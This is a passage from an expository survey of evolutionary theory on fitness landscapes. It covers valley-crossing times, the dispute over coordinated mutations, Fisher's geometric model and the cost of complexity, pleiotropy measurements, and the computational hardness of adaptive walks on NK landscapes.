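Wilke is right that we can't determine from mathematics alone which landscape applies. He cites an estimate by Knowles and McLysaght that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, which suggests that some new functions are only a few mutations away from existing sequences. The theorem still matters because it rules out one possible defence of blind search, that enough parallel attempts would make up for a lack of guidance.

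Chatterjee and colleagues also suggested disabling a known protein with k mutations, then letting many copies of its gene evolve and counting how many recover the function. This would test how often a search succeeds from a given distance. As Wilke points out, biologists would still need to know how close together different useful functions usually are.

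## How long must a population wait for mutations that help only together?

To leave a fitness peak, a population has to pass through genotypes no fitter than its own. The time this takes depends on population size, the mutation rate and how much the intermediate genotypes reduce fitness.

### Two ways across a valley

Suppose mutation A doesn't help alone, but A and B together raise fitness. Each newborn in a population of M individuals acquires A with probability u₁, and each newborn that inherits A acquires B with probability u₂. The individuals are haploid (they have one copy of every gene) and reproduce asexually.

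On one route, sequential fixation, A spreads through the whole population by chance, and B arises later. On the other, stochastic tunnelling, A stays rare, but one of its few carriers acquires B before A dies out. As *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) notes, the two routes require different fitness landscapes. In tunnelling, the double mutant competes with the original genotype, so B must more than make up for the harm done by A. In sequential fixation, the whole population has A's lower fitness by the time B arises, so any mutation that improves on that fitness can spread.

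Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derive the speed of tunnelling from the fate of a single new A mutant. If A is neutral, the mutant's descendants usually die out within a few generations. With probability of about 1/T they last for T generations, and by then there are about T of them. That makes roughly T² births in all, each with a chance u₂ of producing B. A double mutant becomes likely once T² reaches 1/u₂, so T must be about 1/√u₂, and the chance of lasting that long is √u₂. New A mutants appear M·u₁ times per generation, so double mutants arise at a rate of about

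M u₁ √u₂

If A instead lowers fitness by a fraction s, its carriers shrink on average by that fraction each generation. One mutant then leaves 1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s carriers over time, each with a chance u₂ of producing B. The rate is

M u₁ u₂ / s

The first formula holds when s is much smaller than 2√u₂, and the second when s is much larger. Both also require the population to be large enough that A rarely takes over before B appears. For a neutral A, M must be well above 1/√u₂, and for a harmful A, M must exceed about (1/s) ln(s²/u₂). In the neutral case, M must also be small enough that M·u₁ is well below 1, or many A lineages will be growing at once.

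In a population of a million, with both mutation rates at 10^−8, a new A mutant appears every 100 generations. If A is neutral, one in 10,000 of these mutants leads to a double mutant, so the wait is about 10^6 generations. If A reduces fitness by 1%, only one in a million does, and the wait is 10^8 generations. Waiting for both mutations to occur in the same newborn would take 10^10 generations.

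The next table uses the same mutation rates but varies the population size. It gives the number of generations until the first double mutant appears, calculated with Weissman and colleagues' formulas for each range of sizes.

| Population size | A is neutral | A costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^8 |
| 1,000 | 10^8 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10^7 | 10^10 |
| 1 million | 10^6 | 10^8 |
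| 1 billion | 4,000 | 10^5 |

In small populations, a neutral A takes over at the rate u₁ regardless of population size, because a larger population produces more mutants but each has a smaller chance of spreading. A harmful A can spread by chance through 100 individuals almost as easily as a neutral one, but hardly ever through 1,000. Medium-sized populations therefore wait longest, because they are too large for harmful mutations to spread and too small to produce many double mutants.

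Wright's idea that a species escapes a fitness peak more easily when it is split into small groups has some support. In *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Bitbol and Schwab (2014) found that splitting an asexual population significantly speeds up the crossing of a fitness valley only if each group is small enough for the first mutation to spread through it by chance. If that mutation alone reduces fitness by 1%, a population of 10,000 split into 100 nearly isolated groups would produce a double mutant in about 2.5 million generations, compared with 10 billion if undivided.

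A double mutant must also survive while it is rare. If its advantage is b, its chance of surviving is about b, so u₂ in the tunnelling formulas becomes u₂b. For b = 1%, the wait in a population of a million rises tenfold if A is neutral and a hundredfold if A is costly. Srivastava and colleagues note that in sexual populations, recombination with the common genotype splits up the new pair, which can trap a population on a peak it would otherwise leave.

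### How much longer do wider valleys take?

When more than two mutations are needed, how much the intermediates reduce fitness matters even more. The table below is for a population of a million individuals, a rate of 10^−8 for each mutation, and mutations that must occur in a fixed order and never reverse.

| Mutations needed | All intermediates neutral | Each intermediate costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
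| 2 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 3 | 7 × 10^7 | 10^14 |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 10^20 |
| 10 | 7.7 × 10^8 | 10^56 |

When the intermediates reduce fitness, the rate for k mutations is M·u·(u/s)^(k−1), so each extra mutation multiplies the wait by s/u, here a million. *A general multi-scale description of metastable adaptive motion across fitness valleys* (2021) shows that in a landscape with valleys of many widths, populations on any given time scale cross the narrower valleys almost at once and do not cross the wider ones.

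If the intermediates are neutral and the mutation rate is u, the chance that a first mutant's descendants acquire all the remaining mutations is u^(1/2) for two mutations in total, u^(3/4) for three and u^(7/8) for four. Once that chance falls below 1/M, where M is the population size, the first mutation usually spreads through the population by drift before the rest arrive. Each further mutation then adds about 1/u generations to the wait instead of multiplying it.

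Alternative routes shorten these times, but often by less when the intermediates are neutral than when they are costly. If the k mutations can occur in any order, there are k! paths. Weissman and colleagues show that tunnelling becomes k! times faster when the intermediates are costly, but at most k(k − 1) times faster when they are neutral. If any of m different mutations would complete a pair, the rate rises by a factor of m after a costly first mutation, but only by √m after a neutral one. A neutral lineage succeeds by growing unusually large. Having more targets reduces the size it needs, but does not make such growth much more common.

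A population may cross valleys even when single helpful mutations are still available. Suppose a single helpful mutation and a helpful pair both give a 1% advantage. The single mutation succeeds about once in 100 appearances, and the neutral first half of the pair about once in 100,000. Pairs would still succeed more often overall if there were more than 1,000 times as many possible helpful pairs as single helpful mutations, which is plausible near a peak, where few single mutations help. Weissman and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in a surface protein of influenza A, but acknowledge that very little is known about how many helpful pairs exist in general.

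### The dispute over coordinated mutations

The number of helpful pairs is also the main dispute in a long argument about whether such waits limit evolution. In 2004 the biochemist Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, and the physicist David Snoke modelled a duplicated gene whose protein gains a new feature only when several particular amino acids have changed. In their model, the sites are fixed in advance, partial changes bring no benefit, and a damaging mutation elsewhere can disable the copy before all the changes occur. They concluded that even a feature needing two changes would require a population of about 10^9 to become established within 10^8 generations.

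The geneticist Michael Lynch replied in *Simple evolutionary pathways to complex proteins* (2005) that this result came from unwarranted assumptions and unsuitable mathematics. He argued that features involving several amino acids can evolve by many simple pathways in moderately sized populations, within a million years or much less. TalkDesign, a website critical of intelligent design, objected that Behe and Snoke required a completely new binding site, whereas most duplicated proteins modify one they already have.

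In *Waiting for two mutations*, Durrett and Schmidt (2008) calculated how long a population would wait for a specific change in gene regulation. Proteins switch genes on and off by attaching to short DNA sequences called binding sites. In their example, mutation A damages an existing ten-letter site, and mutation B completes a new site elsewhere that already has nine correct letters. The rate of mutation A, u₁, is 10^−7 because any change to the old site counts as damage. The rate of mutation B, u₂, is a third of 10^−8 because only one change completes the new site.

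For fruit flies, with 5 million copies of each chromosome in the population, the pair first appears after about 4,300 years if A is neutral. The total wait for the pair to appear and spread is about 9 million years if it is neutral too, or 400,000 if it has an advantage of 0.01%. Durrett and Schmidt add that with this advantage, the switch still takes less than a million years if A alone reduces fitness by 0.01%. This figure is too low, because they compared the reduction with √u₂, but their own rule for spreading uses √(u₂b), which is 100 times smaller here. The corrected wait is about 60 million years, so their conclusion about flies depends on A being very nearly neutral.

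For humans, with 20,000 chromosome copies and 25 years per generation, the formula gives 216 million years until the pair first appears, and simulations give 162 million. Durrett and Schmidt stress that this is the wait for two mutations specified beforehand. A ten-letter site that could form anywhere in a million letters of DNA would have about 29 near matches to start from, which would cut the wait to about 40 million years under the square-root rule. If 1,000 entirely separate pairs would each have been useful, the first of them would appear in about 160,000 years.

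Durrett and Schmidt also criticised an argument in Behe's 2007 book, *The Edge of Evolution*. Malaria parasites that resist the drug chloroquine almost always share two particular amino acid changes, and Behe estimated that resistance arises once in 10^20 parasites. He applied the same odds to humans and got a wait of 10^15 years for a comparable change. Durrett and Schmidt's figure for humans is about five million times shorter. They attributed the error in such arguments to leaving out the growth of A's lineage. Accounting for that growth replaces u₂ with √u₂.

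Behe answered in a 2009 letter that his figure was an observed frequency rather than a model's output. This is a fair defence of the figure as a fact about malaria. The observed frequency reflects any reduced fitness of the intermediates and the loss of resistant parasites that never spread, while the human estimate assumes a neutral intermediate and covers only the wait until the pair first appears. But we can't infer from the frequency of one trait in one parasite how many pairs of mutations would be useful in humans, so the figure doesn't support Behe's extrapolation.

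The estimated wait can depend more on how strictly one defines the target than on any other assumption. In *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (2007), Durrett and Schmidt calculated how long it would take an eight-letter binding site to appear within a 1,000-letter region in a human population. If the site must match exactly, the wait is 650 million years when the region has no sequence with seven letters correct, and 375,000 years when it has one. If seven correct letters are enough for the protein to attach, the wait is about 60,000 years.

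*The waiting time problem in a model hominin population* (2015) argues that such waits are a serious problem. It cites the figure of 650 million years without mentioning at that point that it applies only when no near match exists, and it treats the looser conditions as special cases. Those conditions are realistic for gene regulation, because proteins often attach to imperfect sites. They may be less realistic for a protein that works only with particular amino acids in particular places.

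*On the waiting time until coordinated mutations get fixed in regulatory sequences* (Hössjer, Bechly and Gauger, 2021) extended the problem to several genes. Each of m genes must gain a binding site from a list specified in advance, anywhere in a regulatory region of about 1,000 letters. The model can allow several alternative sites per gene and a few wrong letters. The paper cites the abrupt appearance of new body plans and organs in the fossil record as motivation for the model.

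When no site brings a benefit, the wait depends on whether mutation can destroy sites already gained. If sites are never lost and can appear in any order, the average wait grows only as the logarithm of m, as in Wilf and Ewens's guessing game. If mutation can destroy sites, the wait grows exponentially, and when m is large, each further gene multiplies it by about 1/p, where p is the chance that a random region already contains a suitable site. For one exact eight-letter site, p is 1.5%, so each gene multiplies the wait by about 66. If one wrong letter is acceptable, p rises to about 32% and the factor falls to about 3.

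The exponential growth therefore comes from requiring all the sites to be present together while selection preserves none of them before then. Hössjer and colleagues' model also allows each new site to have its own advantage, so selection can keep it while the others evolve. Showing that a real organ took too long to evolve would require evidence that its parts were useless until all were in place, and that few other combinations would have worked.

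### Hopping from peak to peak

Valley crossing also changes the complexity catastrophe, because a population can keep adapting after it reaches a local peak, but this raises fitness only slightly on the uncorrelated landscape. With 1,000 loci, a typical local peak has a fitness of about 0.534. A population that could also find every helpful double mutation would stop only at a genotype fitter than all of its roughly half a million single and double mutants. Such a genotype typically has a fitness of 0.547. Including triple mutations raises this to 0.556, still far below the global peak at about 0.815.

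In *Stochastic tunneling across fitness valleys*, Guo, Vucelja and Amir (2019) studied the process on a smoother landscape with 200 sites. Each site affects fitness on its own and through pairwise interactions with about 5% of the other sites. The population accumulates single helpful mutations until none remain, which puts it at a peak. It stays there until a helpful double mutant appears, and then it climbs again. Guo and colleagues calculated the probability of every such move from a starting peak, which let them average over all possible histories without simulating each one.

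They found that the average wait at a peak grows exponentially with the peak's fitness, mainly because higher peaks have exponentially fewer double mutations that lead upward. Average fitness therefore rises as the logarithm of time, so each equal gain takes several times longer than the one before. Individual populations spend long periods on one peak and then improve in short bursts. Long jumps slow down similarly under the doubling law, but in this case the population changes only one or two sites at a time, and successive peaks have related fitness values.

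Evolution is very slow at the settings Guo and colleagues chose. The rise they plot takes about 2 × 10^12 mutations. A population of ten million in which one cell in 10^8 mutates at each division would need about 2 × 10^13 generations to produce that many. More frequent mutation would shorten the time, but the model assumes that each successful mutant spreads before the next one arises, and that assumption fails when mutations are common.

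It also assumes that the environment never changes. Agarwala and Fisher (2019) modelled slowly changing environments and found that populations again alternate between bursts of adaptation and long pauses. But in their model, a pause can end without the population crossing a valley, because a change in the environment can make new mutations helpful.

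## Does each added trait make improvement rarer?

Adding dimensions can slow evolution even on a single smooth hill, with no valleys to cross. Fisher argued this in 1930, a year before he told Wright that more dimensions should mean fewer peaks.

### Fisher's hill

Fisher's geometric model describes an organism by n independent traits instead of N loci. Each trait has a best value, and fitness depends only on the organism's distance z from the point where every trait is at its best. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. Nearly every direction changes every trait at least slightly, so the model assumes universal pleiotropy, meaning that each mutation affects all traits.

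A mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. If θ is the angle between the mutation's direction and the straight line to the optimum, the squared distance afterwards is z² − 2zr cos θ + r². This is less than z² when

cos θ > r / (2z)

With three traits, cos θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, which gives Fisher's result that a mutation helps with probability ½(1 − r/(2z)). With many traits, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given line. As *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) explains, cos θ then approximately follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

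1 − Φ( r√n / (2z) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher’s Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, gives this approximation for more than 10 traits, though it is already close for four. If a mutation covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum (r = 0.1z), it helps about 46% of the time with 4 traits, 31% with 100, and three times in 10 million with 10,000.

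Each added trait makes a mutation less likely to help because less of its movement is typically toward the optimum. For an organism with n traits at distance z from the optimum, the forward part of a random mutation of size r is typically only about r/√n. To help, the mutation must move the organism forward by more than about r²/(2z), because its sideways movement takes the organism that much farther from the optimum however many traits there are.

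Very small mutations help almost half the time regardless of the number of traits, so Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt through small changes. The geneticist Motoo Kimura qualified this in 1983. Most mutations with a small advantage die out by chance while they are rare, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

### From fewer helpful mutations to slower adaptation

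In 2000 the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr used Fisher's model to calculate how fast a population adapts, and called the result the "cost of complexity". He assumed an adaptive walk, in which mutations arise one at a time. The average progress per mutation is then the chance that a mutation helps, times the chance that a helpful mutation survives, times the average distance gained by those that survive.

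All three factors shrink as traits are added. Write x for r√n/(2z), and y for a standard Gaussian variable that measures how far forward the mutation points. A mutation helps if y is greater than x, and it then brings the population closer by about (r/√n)(y − x). For a given r and z, the gain therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The chance of survival is about twice the mutation's fitness advantage, which is proportional to the gain, so it also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Together these two factors give 1/n, and the falling share of helpful mutations slows adaptation further. If fitness is e^(−z²/2), the average progress per mutation is about

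(2r²z / n) × M(x)

where M(x) is the average of (y − x)² over all mutations, with those that don't help counted as zero. M(x) is 1/2 when x is zero and falls as x rises.

With r = 0.1z, going from 4 traits to 100 slows adaptation about 50-fold, with a factor of 25 coming from 1/n and a factor of 2 from M(x). Going from 100 traits to 10,000 slows it about a billionfold, and only a factor of 100 comes from 1/n. For large n, M(x) shrinks roughly as e^(−r²n/(8z²)), so if mutation size stays fixed, adaptation eventually slows exponentially as traits are added.

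*Evolution of clonal populations approaching a fitness peak* dropped the assumption that mutations arise one at a time. It simulated asexual populations in which many mutations competed at once, and organisms with more traits still adapted more slowly.

### What if the steps shrink?

The exponential barrier disappears if mutations get smaller as n grows. Suppose a search tries random steps and keeps every improvement. Long steps gain more when they succeed, while short ones succeed more often. Average progress is greatest at a step length of about 1.22z/√n, where 27% of trials succeed and the average progress per trial is about

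0.20 z / n

The n in this formula is the product of two factors of √n. The step has to be shorter by a factor of √n, and only about 1/√n of its length points towards the optimum. The table compares this search with one whose steps always cover a tenth of the remaining distance.

| Traits | Chance that a step of 0.1z helps | Trials to halve the distance, steps of 0.1z | Trials to halve the distance, best step length |
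|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 350 | 340 |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 9,000 | 3,400 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 million | 13 billion | 34,000 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | effectively endless | 3.4 million |

With the best step length, doubling the number of traits only doubles the number of trials needed. The search must keep shortening its steps as it approaches the optimum, which some evolutionary algorithms do by monitoring how often their trials succeed. Organisms can't choose the size of a mutation, but their mutations vary in size. If a constant share of mutations are close to the best length, progress still falls only as 1/n, although the other mutations are mostly wasted.

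Real populations do worse than this search because they lose most helpful mutations by chance. In Orr's model, the best mutation size is about 1.9z/√n, and progress at that size falls as 1/n² if z stays fixed. The extra factor of n is there because smaller gains are less likely to survive. But if each added trait starts equally far from its own best value, z² grows in proportion to n. Selection is then stronger, and the fraction of the distance covered per mutation falls only as 1/n.

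These results assume an unlimited supply of mutations in every direction. In *Genotypic Complexity of Fisher's Geometric Model*, Hwang, Park and Krug studied organisms with a limited set of mutations, each either present or absent. The possible genotypes are then separate points on the hill, and many of them can be peaks even though the hill is smooth. This can happen with a single trait, because two mutations that each help alone may overshoot the optimum together.

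### Does it help if mutations affect fewer traits?

Orr's calculation assumes that every mutation affects every trait. One objection is that real organisms are modular, so a mutation that affects the jaw, for example, may not affect the liver. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, examined this and other changes to the model and concluded that they reduce the cost only to a limited extent.

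Fisher's formula shows why modularity may not help. Suppose a mutation of length r changes only m of the n traits, and all traits are equally far from their best values. Those m traits are then z√(m/n) from their own optimum. Substituting m for n and this shorter distance for z leaves r√n/(2z) unchanged, because the mutation disturbs fewer traits but those traits together have less room to improve.

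Modularity helps more when all the traits that need to change are in the same module. Suppose an organism has 10,000 traits in modules of 100, and only one module is away from its optimum. With r = 0.1z, 1% of mutations affect that module, and 31% of those help. So about 3 in 1,000 mutations help, compared with 3 in 10 million if every mutation affected every trait.

Affecting fewer traits also makes a mutation more likely to help if its effect on each trait stays the same however many traits it affects. Suppose each of 10,000 traits is one unit from its best value, and a mutation typically shifts each trait it affects by 0.1 units. A mutation that affects all the traits helps three times in 10 million, while one that affects six helps nearly half the time, whatever the total number of traits. How much added traits reduce the chance of improvement therefore depends on how many traits real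 mutations affect, and on how their total effect grows with that number.

### What do mutations do in real organisms?

In *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'* (2008), Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues studied a cross between mice selected for large bodies and mice selected for small ones. They looked for stretches of DNA whose variants accompanied skeletal differences. Most of these stretches affected few of the measured traits, and those that affected more traits also had larger effects on each one. Wagner and colleagues concluded that higher organisms are not subject to a "cost of complexity".

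Wang, Liao and Zhang extended the comparison in 2010 to yeast, nematode worms and mice with individual genes disabled. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, summarizes these results and later ones:

| Organism | What differed | Traits measured | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Stretches of DNA | 70 skeletal traits | 6 |
| Mouse | Disabled genes | 308 body traits | 6 |
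| Yeast | Deleted genes | 279 cell-shape traits | 7 |
| Nematode | Suppressed genes | 44 traits of early embryos | 4 |
| Human | Natural variation, by gene | 558 traits, including diseases | 5 |
| *Arabidopsis* (a small plant) | Single-letter DNA variants | 144 ecological and other traits | 1 |

In each case, most genes or variants affected few traits, while a small number affected many. Two human genes each affected 123 of the 558 traits.

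Wang and colleagues wrote a mutation's total effect as r = an^b, where n is now the number of traits it affects and b describes how the effect grows with n. Orr had assumed b = 0, so the total effect does not depend on n. If the effect on each trait stays the same as n grows, b = 1/2. The yeast data gave b = 0.60, and the *Arabidopsis* data later gave 0.72.

In Orr's formula, the factor r²/n then becomes a²n^(2b−1), which rises with n when b is above 1/2. M(x) still falls as n rises, so adaptation is fastest at an intermediate number of traits. But at b = 0.60, affecting ten times as many traits raises r²/n by a factor of only 1.6. The *Arabidopsis* study also found the strongest signs of selection on variants that affected an intermediate number of traits, as this version of the formula predicts.

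Hermisson and McGregor (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*, argued that the mouse result could be a mapping artefact. A stretch of DNA in that study was long enough to contain several mutations. If two of them affected some of the same traits, the analysis would count those traits once but include both effects, making the effect per trait look too large. In reply, Wagner and colleagues calculated that each of the two mutations would have to affect about 19 traits in the four stretches that affected the most traits. They thought this unlikely, but agreed that a constant effect per trait was a reasonable assumption for now. Both sides accepted that the data contradict Orr's assumption of a constant total effect.

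The yeast result avoids this problem because each strain lacked one known gene. But a typical mutation may affect fewer traits than deleting a whole gene does.

The low counts may also reflect weak measurements. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012) showed that models in which every gene affects every trait, by varying amounts, can produce similar data, because many effects are too small to be statistically significant. Zhang agrees that small effects escape detection. If a 1% change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1%, selection in a population of a million can act on a 0.001% change in that trait, which almost no experiment could detect. But he objects that universal pleiotropy can't be disproved, since its defenders can blame any missing effect on weak statistics. The measurements are therefore good evidence that a gene's large effects are concentrated in a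 few traits, but only weak evidence that its other traits are unaffected.

### Which traits count?

Even if a mutation changes many traits, only those that matter to fitness count towards n. *Low-dimensional genotype-fitness mapping across divergent environments suggests a limiting functions model* (2025) considers two explanations for why mutations that have spread through selection seem to affect fitness in only a few ways. Selection may favour mutations whose side effects are harmless in the current environment but important elsewhere. Or the mutations may always change many traits, but only a few of those traits matter in any one environment. If the second explanation is right, a complex organism may face a low-dimensional problem in each environment, though the dimensions that matter differ between environments.

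Comparing species is difficult because nobody knows how to count an organism's independent traits. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (2026) found that Fisher's model fit differences in mutations' effects better when complexity was assigned to individual genes instead of whole organisms. A single n for each species may therefore be too crude, because complexity can make improvement rarer in some of a species' genes than in others.

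Experiments with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, support another prediction of the model, that helpful mutations become rarer near the optimum. In the work Tenaillon describes, up to 20% of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains, while researchers detected no beneficial mutations in highly fit ones.

This scarcity also limits how close a finite population can stay to the optimum. When helpful mutations are rare enough, the chance spread of slightly harmful ones cancels further progress. If log fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum, Tenaillon gives the resulting loss of log fitness as n/(4N), where n is the number of traits and N is the effective population size (the size that determines how strongly chance acts). With 10,000 traits, a population of 10,000 would lose 22% of its maximum fitness, and a population of a million about 0.25%. In this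 calculation, the loss doesn't depend on modularity or on how many traits each mutation affects. Bacteriophage populations of similar size that started at high and low fitness did converge to similar fitness, but Tenaillon notes that biologists still debate whether such balances exist.

In Orr's model, the optimum is fixed and more complex organisms take smaller steps towards it. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that they take larger steps when the environment keeps changing. A population with more traits waits longer for a helpful mutation and falls further behind the optimum, so larger mutations become useful.

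## Can the climb to a peak be too long to finish?

Random adaptive walks on uncorrelated landscapes soon stop at low peaks, but on other landscapes the climb can be too long to finish. Wright assumed that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". Kaznatcheev (2013) challenged this assumption in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

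### Finding the highest peak and finding any peak

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions where evidence for a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time. For example, it's easy to check whether a given genotype on an NK landscape has a fitness above 0.8, even if finding such a genotype is hard. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

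Weinberger showed in 1996 that deciding whether an NK landscape's highest peak exceeds a given value is NP-complete for K of 3 or more, and in 2000 Wright, Thompson and Zhang extended this to K = 2. At K = 0 or 1, an algorithm can find the highest peak in polynomial time.

The hardness depends on allowing any loci to be a locus's partners. If the partners are the next K loci along the string and K is fixed, an algorithm can find the fittest genotype by moving along the string one locus at a time. For each setting of the last K letters, it keeps only the best total so far, because earlier letters don't affect the remaining contributions. On a ring, it repeats this for each setting of the first K letters. With 1,000 loci and K = 2, that takes about 32,000 steps, although there are about 10^301 genotypes. But the algorithm reads the tables of contributions, which a population can't do.

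A population might only need to find some peak, not necessarily the highest. Problems of this kind belong to a class called polynomial local search (PLS), in which an algorithm can quickly produce a first candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. The hardest are called PLS-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them either.

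Kaznatcheev proved that finding any peak on an NK landscape is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. He started from weighted 2-SAT, a problem already known to be PLS-complete. Each clause specifies a value, true or false, for each of two variables, and adds a set number of points to the score if at least one of them has its specified value. The goal is to find an assignment whose score can't be raised by changing any single variable.

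He turned the puzzle into a landscape with one locus for each variable and one for each clause. Each clause's locus has the loci of the clause's two variables as its partners. It contributes the clause's points if the clause is satisfied, plus 1 if its own allele is 1. The variables' loci contribute nothing themselves. At any peak, every clause locus has allele 1, and the variables' alleles solve the puzzle. An algorithm that could quickly find a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2 could therefore quickly solve every problem in PLS.

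Once all the clause loci have allele 1, the helpful mutations are exactly the changes that improve the puzzle's score, so a theorem that Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 also applies to NK landscapes. For some constant c above zero, there are arbitrarily large NK landscapes with K = 2, each with a starting genotype from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2^(cN) steps. A population that starts there cannot reach a peak quickly by single helpful mutations.

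### A long climb to a peak two mutations away

A climb can be long even if the landscape has a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. Such a landscape always has a direct path to the peak from any genotype. Holding fixed the loci where a genotype already matches the peak leaves a smaller landscape whose only peak is the same one. So at least one mutation at the remaining loci must raise fitness, and it brings the genotype one step closer. However, other mutations may raise fitness more and lead away from the peak.

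*Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (Cohen, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) describes a "winding" landscape that Kaznatcheev constructed in 2019 to exploit this. The table shows a greedy walk on a four-locus version, with fitness values that satisfy the construction's rules.

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours and their fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1000 (2), 0100 (1), 0010 (1), 0001 (1) |
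| 1000 | 2 | 1100 (4), 1010 (3), 1001 (3) |
| 1100 | 4 | 1110 (7), 1101 (5) |
| 1110 | 7 | 1111 (10) |
| 1111 | 10 | 0111 (12), 1011 (11) |
| 0111 | 12 | 0011 (14) |
| 0011 | 14 | none: the only peak |

The greedy walk takes six steps to reach a peak that differs from the starting genotype at only two loci. The two-step route 0000, 0010, 0011 is also uphill, but the greedy walk skips it because its first step raises fitness by 1, while the greedy choice raises it by 2.

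The walk first climbs to the best setting of the first two loci, which is 11. It then changes the last two loci to 11, which reverses the effects of the first two, so the walk has to undo its earlier changes. With each extra pair of loci, the walk completes the previous climb, changes the new pair, and then makes an equally long climb that undoes the first. A walk over N loci therefore takes 2^(N/2 + 1) − 2 steps, which is 2, 6, 14 and 30 steps for 2, 4, 6 and 8 loci. With 120 loci, the greedy walk takes about 2.3 × 10^18 steps. At one step per second, that is 73 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe.

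Real populations don't always take the best available step, so a simulation is a useful check. Strimbu (2019), in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, simulated 200 organisms on a winding landscape with 20 loci, where the greedy walk takes 2,046 steps. In a typical run, the population started two mutations from the peak, moved away until it averaged about eight mutations from it, and reached the peak after about 2,900 rounds. On a smooth landscape, also with 20 loci, populations needed about 750 rounds.

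Strimbu considered this consistent with the 2,046 greedy steps, but the population can't have followed that path. Only about two organisms mutated per round, and each mutation had a 1 in 20 chance of hitting the next locus on the greedy path. That allows about 290 greedy steps in 2,900 rounds, so the population must have taken shortcuts. The simulation shows that a realistic population can make a long detour, but it tested only one size of landscape, so it doesn't show that the detour grows exponentially.

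A walk that chooses helpful mutations at random can also take too long. Kaznatcheev applied a 2006 theorem by Matoušek and Szabó, who studied algorithms for linear programming. It shows that, for large N, there are single-peaked landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis on which a random adaptive walk from a random start almost always takes at least e^(cN^(1/3)) steps to reach the peak, for some constant c. This grows more slowly than the greedy walk's 2^(N/2 + 1), but faster than any power of N. If c were 1, the minimum would be about 22,000 steps with 1,000 loci and about 10^43 with a million.

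### Which patterns of interaction allow long climbs?

Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of interactions in the winding landscape must grow as the square of the number of loci. Researchers then asked whether sparser interactions guarantee a short climb. The interactions form a graph, with a line between any two loci that affect each other's contribution to fitness.

Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (*Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, 2019) proved that if the graph of interactions between loci is a tree (it has no loops) and each of the N loci has two alleles, every uphill path has at most N(N + 1)/2 steps, however large or small the effects are. They also found a quadratic limit when each locus interacts with at most two others. But with three alleles per locus, even a simple chain of interactions allows an exponentially long climb.

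Computer scientists use a measure called pathwidth to describe slightly richer graphs. Imagine a window sliding over the loci. Every group of interacting loci must be in the window together at some point, and a locus that leaves can't come back. The pathwidth is one less than the number of loci the window must be able to hold. A chain has pathwidth 1, because the window needs to hold only two neighbours at a time.

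| Interactions, with two alleles per locus | Longest uphill path | Greedy walk | Shortest uphill path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most N steps | At most N steps | At most N steps |
| Tree | At most N(N + 1)/2 steps | At most N(N + 1)/2 steps | At most N(N + 1)/2 steps |
| Pathwidth 2 | Can be exponential | Can be exponential | Unknown |
| Pathwidth 3 | Can be exponential | Can be exponential | Can be exponential |

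Cohen and colleagues built a landscape of pathwidth 7 on which greedy walks take exponentially many steps. Later constructions reduced the pathwidth to 2, as Kaznatcheev (2024) recounts in *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth*. One of these, from *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (2025), has a single peak, and each locus interacts with at most three others. With 6n loci, a greedy walk can take 7(2^n − 1) steps, which is about 7 million for 120 loci and 8 × 10^18 for 360.

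A random walk would be fast on the same landscape. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) studied landscapes whose loci can be ordered so that each locus's better allele depends only on earlier loci. At each step, a random walk has at least a 1/N chance of picking the earliest wrong locus. Once corrected, that locus never changes back, because all the earlier ones are already right. The walk therefore takes at most N² steps on average, or about 130,000 with 360 loci. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez also proved that several other search methods are fast on these landscapes, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts harmful changes.

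Real populations behave like something between a greedy walk and a random one, and are closer to greedy when some available mutations are enormously more advantageous than others. Choosing steps at random also can't help if no short uphill path exists.

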